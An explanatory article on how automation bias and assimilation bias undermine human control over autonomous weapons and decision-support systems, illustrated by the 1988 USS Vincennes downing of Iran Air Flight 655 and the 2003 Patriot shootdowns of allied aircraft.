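# Automation bias and assimilation bias as obstacles to human control over autonomous weapons

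## The two biases and the job of supervising a weapon

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output more than its accuracy warrants, even against contrary evidence. Assimilation bias is the tendency to interpret new or ambiguous information so that it fits what one already believes or expects. Researchers described both in civilian cockpits, offices and university laboratories. They matter for weapons because many weapons can now find, select or attack targets by themselves, and the usual safeguard is a person who approves the attack or can stop it. That safeguard helps only if the person sometimes overrides the machine, and does so in the right cases.

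### What the machine does and what the human still has to do

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the law of war, uses nearly the same definition. Someone activates the weapon with a general description of a target, and its sensors and software then find and attack a match. According to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), whoever activates the weapon therefore cannot know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when and where. This is true of simple weapons too. The ICRC's example is the landmine, which explodes under anything heavy enough. Most of the human's work comes before activation, in choosing the place, the hours and the kind of target.

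Many of the weapons that fit the ICRC's definition are air-defence systems with an automatic mode. In that mode, the launcher fires at whatever matches its target profile unless the crew stops it. Otherwise, the crew approves each engagement. Switching to automatic mode changes the crew's job from deciding to watching, although the people and screens stay the same. A 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which the ICRC cites, found 154 weapon systems with autonomy in some part of targeting, 49 of which met the ICRC's definition.

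Whether such a weapon counts as autonomous while its crew approves every shot depends on the definition, which a United Nations group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) spent three years on. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, covers systems that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, as EJIL: Talk! noted in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). At a session shortly before the adoption, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. On that reading, an air-defence battery with an automatic mode probably qualifies even while it is in manual mode,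 although the mode in use matters more to the crew's psychology than the legal label does.

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets but does not itself release a weapon. The survey that the ICRC cites counted 50 systems that recognise targets automatically and leave the decision to attack to an operator. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, an August 2026 article from a law-of-war centre at West Point, says that an autonomous weapon selects the target, while a decision-support tool informs a human who selects it. This distinction disappears if the human approves everything on the list, because the software has then in practice selected the targets, even though its code has not changed. This is the main reason automation bias matters for systems that nobody would call autonomous weapons.

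### In the loop, on the loop

A weapon with a human in the loop cannot attack until a human approves, while one with a human on the loop attacks unless a human stops it. The practical difference is that if the operator does nothing, because of doubt or distraction, only the weapon with a human on the loop attacks.

Supervisory control is the wider engineering term for an arrangement in which a human monitors an automated process and intervenes when needed, instead of performing the task. Engineers adopted it for machines that nobody could steer directly, such as spacecraft and deep-sea vehicles, where signals take too long to arrive. The ICRC uses the term specifically for on-the-loop supervision. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, uses it more broadly. His *Staying in the loop* (2016) replaces the question of whether a weapon is autonomous with the question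 of what level of supervisory control a human has over it, and classifies those levels.

According to the ICRC, a supervisor needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for doing so, such as a communication link or a physical switch. Each is harder to provide than it sounds. Awareness has to include what the machine is about to do, because a supervisor who learns of an engagement at launch has learned of it too late. This requires a predictable machine in a predictable environment. A reliable weapon can still be unpredictable. One that homes in on radar signals may work every time, even though the person who launched it does not know which radar it will hit or who is standing nearby. The supervisor also needs enough time to understand the problem as well as to press the button. Stopping the machine can itself be dangerous. An aircraft cannot halt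 in mid-air while its pilot works out what the autopilot was doing, and a crew that shuts down its air defence may be doing so while a real missile is approaching.

A supervisor can have all of this and still approve whatever appears on the screen. The ICRC lists automation bias among the reasons why on-the-loop supervision is no "magic bullet", along with what it calls the moral buffer, the operator's habit of shifting responsibility onto the machine. So the list needs a fourth item, independent judgment. The operator has to assess the target in a way that could lead to a different conclusion from the machine's. Diplomats and campaigners who call for "meaningful human control" want humans to have enough information, time and power over an attack for their control to be real. An inspector could more or less check those three things, but independent judgment, which the two biases undermine,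 is much harder to check.

### Automation bias

Most definitions of automation bias resemble the one in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), which is over-reliance on an automated system, even in the face of contradictory information. Relying on a machine that performs better than a human is sensible, so it isn't over-reliance. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of a US Navy F/A-18 launching by catapult from an aircraft carrier. The flight manual tells the pilot to stay out of the loop, because the computer sets the angle of the aircraft better than even an elite pilot does and manual corrections cause crashes. A pilot who keeps both hands off the stick during the launch is therefore not showing automation bias. Diagnosing the bias requires knowing how accurate the machine was in those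 conditions and what the operator could have known about that, as well as what the operator did.

The bias produces two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice from a machine. In a simulator experiment that Kathleen Mosier and colleagues ran in 1992, an automated checklist told pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire, and those who shut it down made this error. An error of omission is failing to notice a problem, or to act on it, because the machine gave no alert. A pilot makes this error when the autopilot lets the aircraft drift off its altitude, no alarm sounds, and the pilot does not compare the altimeter with the flight plan. For a weapon, approving a wrongly proposed target is an error of commission, and missing an incoming aircraft that the system failed to flag is an error of omission. The distinction is less clear in on-the-loop control, where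 an operator who watches a weapon engage the wrong aircraft and lets it continue has both accepted a wrong classification and failed to act because nothing signalled a problem.

Writers often confuse automation bias with complacency, which means checking the raw data less often than the machine's record justifies. Complacency concerns attention over hours or weeks, and it can go on for years without any mistake if the machine keeps being right. Automation bias shows up in a particular decision. Both are present when an operator misses contrary evidence by not looking, but only automation bias is present when the operator sees that the instruments contradict the machine and follows the machine anyway.

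In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, users follow the machine without consulting contrary evidence within easy reach. In the strong form, they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues treat the weak form, which looks much like complacency, as a kind of negligence. They describe the strong form as deference, in which the operator treats the machine as the higher authority. The weak form fits the explanation in the research literature that people use the machine's cue as a shortcut because checking takes effort, while the strong form fits the rival explanation that they trust the machine too much. Showing operators the contrary evidence should therefore help with the shortcut but may do little about deference.

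Both forms presuppose that contrary evidence existed and that the operator could have used it. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction when every instrument agrees with it has not shown bias. Jovchevski and colleagues extend the point to workload. If an organisation gives its operators far more decisions than anyone could check, the resulting errors are not automation bias and are the responsibility of whoever set the pace. Not everyone uses the term this narrowly, but doing so separates two faults with different remedies, because training operators to be more sceptical achieves nothing if they have no time to check.

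According to a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which Jovchevski and colleagues summarise, the bias grows when the machine recommends a specific action instead of only helping with the analysis, and when it doesn't show the user a confidence level for each case. Workload and time pressure also contribute. Later work found the bias in people with only one task, such as reading a scan for cancer, although divided attention had long been the standard explanation.

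### Assimilation bias and its two sources

The term assimilation bias comes from research on office computers. In their 1987 chapter "Paradox of the active user", John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson tried to explain why people had so much trouble learning to use computers and why their skill then levelled off well short of mastery. Part of their answer was that people interpret a new system through what they already know. Someone who treats a word processor as an improved typewriter gets going quickly, because the comparison is mostly a good one. Where the comparison fails, the user overlooks things a typewriter could not do and misreads what is happening on the screen. The bias probably persists partly because it is often useful.

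The other source is a 1979 experiment in which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half of them in favour of the death penalty and half against. Every student read about two studies, one suggesting that the penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Each group found the study on its own side more convincing and criticised the other, a tendency Lord, Ross and Lepper called biased assimilation. After reading the same evidence, the two groups reported that their views had moved further apart.

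These are different failures, although one definition covers both. Carroll and Rosson's users misunderstood how a system worked, while the students in the 1979 experiment judged evidence by whether it agreed with their views. In a control room, an operator making the first error might misread a new display because the old console used the same symbol for something else. An operator making the second would read the display correctly but misjudge the aircraft.

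Sharkey, an academic who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that argues for limits on robot weapons, brought the term "assimilation bias" into the weapons debate. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey's short primer for the states negotiating on the subject, starts from the distinction between fast automatic thinking and slow deliberate thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made popular. It argues that stress and hurry leave operators with only the fast kind, which "infers and invents causes and intentions". Sharkey calls this assimilation bias. For example, an observer who expects fighters sees a group of people loading muckrakes onto a truck and mistakes the muckrakes for rifles.

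The sourcing for assimilation bias is a little loose. Sharkey attributes the term to the literature on supervisory control but cites Carroll and Rosson, who studied people learning office software. The same primer cites the 1979 experiment, which fits the muckrake example much better, as the source for confirmation bias. Sharkey can point to an experiment with a missile-control interface for automation bias, but there is only the muckrake illustration for assimilation bias in weapons. This doesn't make the idea wrong, but evidence for it in combat has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from what investigators found after particular incidents. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 calls on states to mitigate automation bias but does not mention assimilation bias.

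Many psychologists use the more familiar term "confirmation bias" for all the ways in which people favour what they already believe, including what they look for and what they remember. Sharkey uses it more narrowly, for selecting information that confirms a prior belief, as when an operator checks only the displays likely to support "hostile". Assimilation bias affects how people interpret information once they have it, as when an operator watches an aircraft turn away and takes the turn for the start of an attack run. When a whole crew in combat interprets its data as the attack it has been expecting, this is called scenario fulfilment.

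### When the two biases meet

Automation bias pulls the operator towards the machine's output, and assimilation bias pulls towards the operator's expectation. Sometimes those are the same place. For an air-defence crew looking at an unknown aircraft, the combinations are these:

| Machine's classification | Crew expects | Automation bias favours | Assimilation bias favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
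| Hostile | An attack | Firing | Firing |
| Hostile | Harmless traffic | Firing | Holding fire |
| Not hostile | An attack | Holding fire | Firing |
| Not hostile, or no alert | Harmless traffic | Holding fire | Holding fire |

When the machine reports a hostile aircraft and the crew expects one, neither bias gives the crew a reason to doubt a false alarm. If the machine mistakes an attacker for an airliner and the crew expects an airliner, the same agreement lets the attacker through. If the machine wrongly reports a hostile aircraft to a crew that expects an airliner, the crew's expectation may save the airliner, but more by luck than by judgment, because the same expectation would have made them slow to believe a correct warning.

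Accounts of "trusting the machine too much" leave out the case in the third row. The machine correctly identifies the aircraft as harmless, but the crew is sure it is under attack and overrides the machine or misreads its display. The crew causes the mistaken attack, and advice to trust the machine less would make things worse.

Algorithm aversion can produce the same behaviour for a different reason. It means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right or more reliable than one's own judgment, and in the research that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, it appears especially in people who have seen the machine make a mistake. An operator with algorithm aversion objects to the source of the advice, whereas one with assimilation bias objects to its content and would have accepted the same machine's advice had it matched expectations. The two can be hard to tell apart after an incident, but it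 helps to know whether the crew had seen the system fail before and whether they accepted its other outputs on the same day.

The two biases can also work in sequence. Suppose the software labels an aircraft hostile early on, from little data, and the operator accepts the label, perhaps because of automation bias. Assimilation bias then leads the operator to interpret each ambiguous reading that follows, such as a change of speed or a garbled radio call, to fit the label. By the end, the operator can sincerely report having weighed several separate pieces of evidence, even though their interpretation of each one depended on the first label, which the software may have since corrected.

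### How many errors get past a reviewer

Simple arithmetic shows what a reviewer is worth. If a system proposes N targets, a share *e* of them are wrong, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the wrong ones, then the number of wrong targets that remain is

N × e × (1 − c).

In an invented example, a system proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 (5%) are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors leaves 10 wrong targets on the list, while one who catches 10% leaves 45. In either case, the organisation using the system could truthfully say that a human approved every target left on the list.

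The catch rate means little by itself, though, because anyone can reach 100% by rejecting everything. The reviewer also wrongly rejects some share *f* of the 950 valid targets. With a few assumed values for *f*, the invented case looks like this:

| Reviewer | c | f | Wrong targets approved | Valid targets rejected | Wrong share of approved targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 5.0% |
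| Approves nearly everything | 0.1 | 0.02 | 45 | 19 | 4.6% |
| Rejects one in ten at random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 45 | 95 | 5.0% |
| Careful | 0.8 | 0.1 | 10 | 95 | 1.2% |

The random reviewer rejects 100 of 1,000 targets, which would look like diligence in an audit, but the approved list still contains, on average, the same share of wrong targets as the original. An outsider can therefore learn very little from a rejection rate about whether the human is exercising control. The better test is whether the reviewer rejects wrong targets at a higher rate than valid ones.

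Which kind of mistake is worse depends on the weapon. On a list of buildings to bomb, wrongly rejecting a target usually loses a military opportunity, while wrongly approving one may kill a family. When a ship is under missile attack, wrongly rejecting a target may let a missile sink the ship. Valid targets outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1 here, so if reviewers reject an extra 1 percent of each, they lose 9.5 valid targets and remove only half a wrong one. Reviewers therefore have to tell valid targets from wrong ones, which takes time and evidence.

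The formula also treats *e* and *c* as independent, which they probably are not. If engineers cut the error rate from 5% to 1% and the reviewers stop checking because the machine is nearly always right, *c* falls to zero and 10 wrong targets remain, the same number as with the less accurate machine and careful reviewers.

A reviewer who works from the machine's own data catches fewer errors for a different reason, which more effort cannot fix. Suppose half of the 50 errors come from bad source data, such as an out-of-date record of who uses a building, and half from the way the software processed good data. A reviewer who sees only the same record cannot detect the first 25. Catching 80% of the rest removes 20, so 30 wrong targets remain instead of the 10 given by the formula. Adding a second reviewer who sees the same bad record only reduces the total to 26, whereas two reviewers with separate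 evidence, each catching 80% independently, would leave 2.

Air defence operators can also count the same evidence twice. IFF (identification friend or foe) is radio equipment that queries an aircraft and reads its coded reply. Crews use it to avoid friendly fire, a mistaken attack on their own or allied forces. A missing reply may mean that the aircraft is an enemy, or that it is a friend with broken equipment. If the software classified an aircraft as hostile partly because no reply came, an operator who sees no reply on the IFF panel and treats that as confirmation is counting the same fact twice. A voice call to the pilot would provide new evidence.

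Shared expectations undermine human review just as shared data does. Sharkey gives the example of a man firing a rifle. An observer may take him for a fighter, but a quick look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf that is after his goats. Software that scores armed men as threats will flag him. A reviewer who has spent months learning that armed men in that district are fighters will agree, even with full access to the video, unlimited time and a working stop button, and probably won't look for evidence of another reason for the shooting.

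## The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack them, but the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the plane climbing the whole way. Aegis tracks aircraft by radar, guides missiles to them and shares the tracks with other ships.

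Most of what is known about those minutes comes from the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. His team compared the crew's testimony with the Aegis tapes, which logged the aircraft's movements and most of the operators' button presses, but not what the captain and his two senior officers did at their consoles.

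### Expecting an attack

The Iran–Iraq War had spread to shipping in the Persian Gulf, where US warships were escorting tankers. After an Iraqi aircraft attacked USS Stark by mistake in May 1987, the US revised its rules so that captains did not have to be shot at before responding. In April 1988, Iranian fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas during a battle with US ships. Iran had moved at least one F-14 to the same airfield in late June, and intelligence reports warned of an unusual attack over the Fourth of July weekend. Vincennes had not been in combat before.

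The regional command also ordered its ships to label every aircraft coming out of Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Its guidance on suicide attacks said that an attacker would probably behave normally until the last moment, so the crew had very little they could treat as evidence that an aircraft was harmless. Traffic at Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport, suggested that an aircraft from there was more likely to be civilian. Ten civilian flights were scheduled for that Sunday, while the airport's F-14s had been flying about one patrol a day.

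The crew was already fighting when the airliner took off. At about 06:15 GMT an Iranian gunboat had fired on the ship's helicopter. Captain Will Rogers chased the boats at high speed and opened fire on them at 06:43. Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, adds in *The Fog of War* that the pursuit took Vincennes into Iranian waters against standing orders, and that some other officers thought Rogers had created the emergency himself. When a forward gun jammed during the fight, the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell across the combat information centre, the room where the crew watched the radar and controlled the weapons.

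### Seven minutes

The distances and altitudes below are those that Aegis recorded, in nautical miles and feet.

| GMT | Distance | Altitude | In the combat information centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | An operator labels the new track "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 | The track's number changes from 4474 to 4131 |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 | The crew begins radio warnings, and nobody answers |
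| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | A supervisor reports a military IFF reply, and "F-14" spreads through the room |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | Rogers's air-warfare adviser tells the task-force commander that the ship will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | Rogers holds fire and has a fire-control radar pointed at the aircraft |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Reports of a descent reach Rogers, who decides to fire |
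| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | Two missiles leave the ship and hit 21 seconds later |

The airline schedule could have identified the aircraft as an airliner at the start. A task-force message of 28 June listed Flight 655 as leaving Bandar Abbas at 09:50 local time (06:20 GMT) on Tuesdays and Sundays, and on the day it was shot down it left 27 minutes late. According to the Fogarty report, the identification supervisor looked at the schedule when the track first appeared. Cox writes that the sailor who checked didn't find the flight, partly because of the dark room, a time-zone difference and the delay. The time-zone difference doesn't explain much, because Cox puts take-off at 09:47, and someone who ignored time zones would have found a flight due three minutes later.

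The F-14 label came from the IFF equipment. Civilian airliners reply to an IFF query in Mode III, which military aircraft also use, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 replied in Mode III throughout. At about 06:50, the identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply with a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The area being queried did not move with the selected aircraft unless the operator moved it by hand, so the supervisor was still querying Bandar Abbas while the airliner flew towards the ship. Atmospheric conditions that morning were carrying signals unusually far, and a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas probably answered.

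The Mode II reply came only once, and the Aegis record for the airliner never included it, but an operator still typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screens. A minute later another officer, who had watched the aircraft climb through 8,000 or 9,000 feet, jumped up and told Rogers and the adviser that it might be commercial. Rogers acknowledged him with a raised hand. He then held fire as the aircraft passed the 20-mile point, where he had permission to shoot, because nobody had detected an F-14's radar. By Fogarty's estimate, Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding, and he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats.

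Aegis had humans in the loop. Several crew members had to act before it could fire, and nothing in the software rushed them towards a launch. The officer coordinating the ship's air defence, who was new to the post, kept pressing the wrong buttons, and Aegis kept returning a message to select a weapon. Meanwhile, another operator requested a guidance radar 23 times, according to Fogarty's timeline, before the required steps in the firing sequence were complete.

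### What Aegis displayed and what the crew had to work out

Rogers and his senior officers sat before four large screens that showed each track's position, course, speed and label. The screens could not show altitude in real time, so an officer had to read it from a small text readout on a console, which gave the current figure but did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Rogers did not normally use his readout and relied on operators better trained to read theirs.

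*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, traces the missing trend indicator to the 1970s. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had served on ships with Aegis's forerunners. He argued for a display of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, but lost the argument. Operators in combat therefore had to remember or write down an earlier altitude and compare it with the current one. Jaffe recalled that the Navy gave its comments on the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours.

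In radio warnings to the pilot, the ship's operators gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. Each figure was correct, and anyone who compared them would have seen that the aircraft was climbing. The last two of these warnings came well after the aircraft was reported as an F-14, so the crew's belief had not stopped the operators from reading the altitude correctly.

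### Where the descent came from

No sensor on the Vincennes recorded a descent before the missiles hit, but several crew members remembered one. There are at least two mechanical explanations for the discrepancy.

The airliner's track number on the Vincennes changed during the encounter. USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, had reported the airliner over the ships' data link as track 4131. Aegis matched this to its own track 4474, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. At 06:51 a British warship joined the link and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Cox states as fact that Rogers then asked about 4474 and received accurate information about that aircraft, a Navy jet descending towards its carrier, instead of the airliner. *Machine Failing* presents this only as a reconstruction by a Navy captain, Kristen Dotterway, and notes that Aegis did not alert operators when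 a track number changed.

The tapes offer some support for it. An operator called up 4474 for five seconds at 06:52, when that aircraft was flying at 448 knots. The identification supervisor later remembered the supposed F-14 at 445 knots, although the airliner was doing about 380. Fogarty ruled out a "track crossover", but only because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, which leaves open whether somebody looked up the old number. The timing is a bigger problem, because Fogarty found that the altitudes reaching Rogers were correct until about 06:53:45. The system had dropped 4474 by about 06:53:40 at the latest, forty seconds after the operator called it up. Looking up the wrong aircraft may have given someone the idea of a descent, but it can't have supplied the reports that followed.

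Those reports came from the tactical information coordinator, who called out the aircraft's range and altitude at every gap on the internal circuit and was shouting by the end. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have confused range with altitude, or called out ranges that others heard as altitudes. The figures fit this explanation rather well. The reported descent was 1,000 feet per mile, exactly the rate someone would get by reading an approaching aircraft's distance in miles as its altitude in thousands of feet. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. If this explanation is right, any aircraft flying towards the ship would have seemed to be descending, whatever the crew expected.

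### Scenario fulfilment

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the formal hearings had closed, why the testimony differed so much from the tapes. From their analysis, he concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role". He thought that after the Mode II report, the coordinator had distorted the data "in an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". He called this scenario fulfilment. The coordinator also seems to have thought the air-defence officer weak and taken over as an informal leader, whose reports the others accepted.

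His superiors weighed it differently. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, called scenario fulfilment the most reasonable explanation. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the altitude error the most puzzling mistake and wrote that the investigation had not satisfactorily explained it. Crowe also noted that three others supported the coordinator's account but may not have reached it independently. If all four were repeating what one person had said over the headset, their accounts would count as only one piece of evidence.

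In October 1988 the House Armed Services Committee heard from several psychologists, including Richard Nisbett of the University of Michigan. Nisbett spoke about expectancy bias, which is much the same as assimilation bias. According to Silver, Daly and Styles (1988) in *COSSA Washington Update*, a newsletter for social scientists, he called the supposed descent the most striking error. He said that the investigators seemed to attribute it to expectations of an attack, and that this was "certainly consistent with psychological research on judgment". His testimony offers limited support because he was commenting on the Navy's explanation and had not examined the crew.

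The best evidence for assimilation bias, apart from the altitude reports, is that the crew read several ambiguous facts as signs of an F-14. Once they believed the aircraft was an F-14, they took its lack of radar emissions to mean that its radar was off, and its silence to mean that it was ignoring them. Rogers considered its position, three or four miles from the centre of a 20-mile-wide corridor, unusual for an airliner. The crew took an Iranian patrol aircraft to the west to be the F-14's spotter. Rogers's air-warfare adviser admitted that the holiday warning, the arrival of the F-14s and the gunfight had influenced his judgment.

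*Machine Failing* disagrees, arguing that later examinations have undermined scenario fulfilment and point to information overload and unwieldy displays. This probably explains how the errors arose. The IFF equipment made it easy to attribute one aircraft's reply to another, and a column of numbers with no trend made it easy to mistake an approach for a dive. Fogarty himself recommended looking for ways to make the IFF query follow the selected aircraft and to show altitude on the large screens, and Crowe wanted the word "ascending" or "descending" there too. But poor displays don't explain why the errors went uncorrected. Crist pointed out that the adviser had the correct altitude on a console directly in front of him and never looked, even as the reports grew more hysterical. An officer who found a dive surprising would have had a reason to look. Most likely, the displays caused the errors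 and the crew's expectations kept anyone from checking them.

### What USS Sides made of the same aircraft

The frigate's crew had simpler equipment but came closer to identifying the aircraft correctly. They tracked it climbing, read a Mode III code, and heard the Vincennes crew call it an F-14. Two of them judged it to be a "Haj" flight, the sailors' name for this regular Iran Air service. They remembered telling the officer in charge of the watch, who did not remember hearing it. Another witness described growing excitement and yelling about a commercial aircraft.

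David Carlson, the captain of the USS Sides, judged the aircraft no threat. The Fogarty report lists his reasons as the aircraft's path relative to his ship, an F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar emissions, and precedent. He noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and turned his attention to the patrol aircraft. Cox goes further and writes that Carlson took it for an airliner, which is a different judgment, because an F-14 on a harmless course would also have been no threat to Sides.

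The comparison suggests that people under less pressure could interpret the data correctly. It doesn't isolate the effect of the F-14 label, since Sides was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading for it. According to Cox, Carlson kept his assessment to himself because he assumed that Vincennes, with its Aegis radar, had the better picture. If so, the clearest case of excessive trust in Aegis that morning was aboard Sides, and it deprived Rogers of a second opinion.

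### Did the crew reject what the machine told them?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, use the shootdown as their example of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this output. They cite a 2024 brief by Kahn and colleagues, which contrasts the Navy's preference for human decisions with the Army's reliance on automation in its Patriot missile batteries. The brief also says that Aegis identified a civilian aircraft, but that the crew "did not seem to recognize the information", in which case they could not have rejected it.

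The Fogarty report does not support the claim about Aegis either. Crowe wrote that the system "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft being tracked", and that this remained a matter for human judgment. Aegis had recorded an aircraft climbing in an air corridor and replying in Mode III. Fogarty's analysts, who had weeks and knew what had happened, later concluded from the tapes and other sources that this was a normal commercial flight. In the combat information centre, the same data were consistent with an airliner but did not prove it was one, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed commercial routes. The only identifications in the system were those people had entered, first "unknown assumed enemy" and then "F-14".

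So Aegis gave the crew no "civilian airliner" output to reject. They also accepted nearly everything else it gave them, including the range and course, which people who distrust a machine don't do. The best evidence for algorithm aversion is the air-warfare adviser's statement to investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". *Machine Failing* also cites a *Newsweek* report that the officer directing the ship's weapons was uncomfortable with computers and covered his screen in sticky notes. Both men seem to have preferred hearing from colleagues to reading a display. But those colleagues were supposed to be reading Aegis to them, and the adviser said he had no reason to doubt their reports. This is better described as misplaced trust in the crew than as algorithm aversion.

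### Would more trust in the machine have saved the aircraft?

Fogarty wrote that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had used Aegis as his only source of tactical information. Crist believed that the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. If so, checking the altitude readout could have saved the 290 people on board.

Crowe disagreed. He argued that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have attacked, and that without the F-14 report it would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", which Rogers would have had to treat in the same way. Crowe was defending a captain he had decided not to blame, so his opinion should carry somewhat less weight. But Fogarty's list of sixteen reasons for the decision supports him. By a rough count, only four conflict with the tapes: the Mode II reply, the descent at increasing speed, an apparent veer towards another US ship,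 and the manoeuvre into an attack position. If the crew had paid perfect attention to Aegis, those four would have been removed, but Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft approaching from a military airfield during a battle and not answering the radio. He might well have waited longer, but it is much less certain that he would have held fire altogether.

Advice to trust the machine would also have been ambiguous. The radar data pointed to an airliner, but the large screens labelled the aircraft "F-14" and the IFF equipment had displayed a military reply. An officer who deferred to the most prominent display in the room would have fired. The crew needed to know which information came from a sensor tracking the aircraft and which a colleague had typed in, and to compare two altitudes taken a few seconds apart.

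More evidence from outside Aegis would also have helped. The obvious source was the pilot, who was talking to air traffic control for much of the flight. But US ships in the Gulf had only one radio for the civilian band, which was set to the distress frequency and could take an hour to retune. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to that frequency during the climb. Even if he had been, the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. One, on the military distress frequency, was addressed to an "Iranian F-14".

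## Patriot missiles and the allied aircraft they shot down, 2003

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating Patriot, a ground-based air and missile defence system, shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. One was a Royal Air Force Tornado, which the system had classified as a missile. The other was a US Navy F/A-18, which was near the path of a reported ballistic missile that probably did not exist. Writers on automation bias often cite Patriot because the error began in the equipment, whereas on the Vincennes people had typed in the wrong identification. But the Tornado seems to be the only one of the two cases in which someone looked at a wrong classification and decided to fire on the basis of it.

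### How a Patriot battery engages a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a van where two people watch the radar tracks and control the missiles. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries. According to the 2024 brief by Kahn and colleagues, the system can identify each track from its location, speed, electronic emissions and reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The crew then sees a symbol that may stand for an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery.

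The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, noted that Patriot units in Iraq in 2003 were there to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, but they had no assigned role against aircraft. Crews therefore had little reason to fire at anything the system classified as an aircraft. The main danger to friendly pilots was that the system would misclassify their aircraft as missiles.

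A Patriot operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. In either mode, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, argues that this logic suited Safeguard but was too brittle for the lower atmosphere, where objects are more numerous and harder to tell apart. It was also nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement. When Patriot was introduced in 1984, the Army's guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

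During the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic because Iraqi Scud missiles left too little time for people to handle each step. The Army was very pleased with the results. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002, Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default.

### The British Tornado, 23 March

At 02:48 local time on 23 March, a Patriot missile hit Tornado ZG710, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a British board of inquiry that had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses.

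The battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the track by IFF, got no reply and fired, as their rules of engagement allowed. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense".

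The software mistook a Tornado coming in to land for an anti-radiation missile because its criteria for such missiles were very broad. Programmers had based them on the many types in use around the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. One criterion was the absence of an IFF reply, so the crew were in effect counting the same evidence twice when they queried the track and got no reply.

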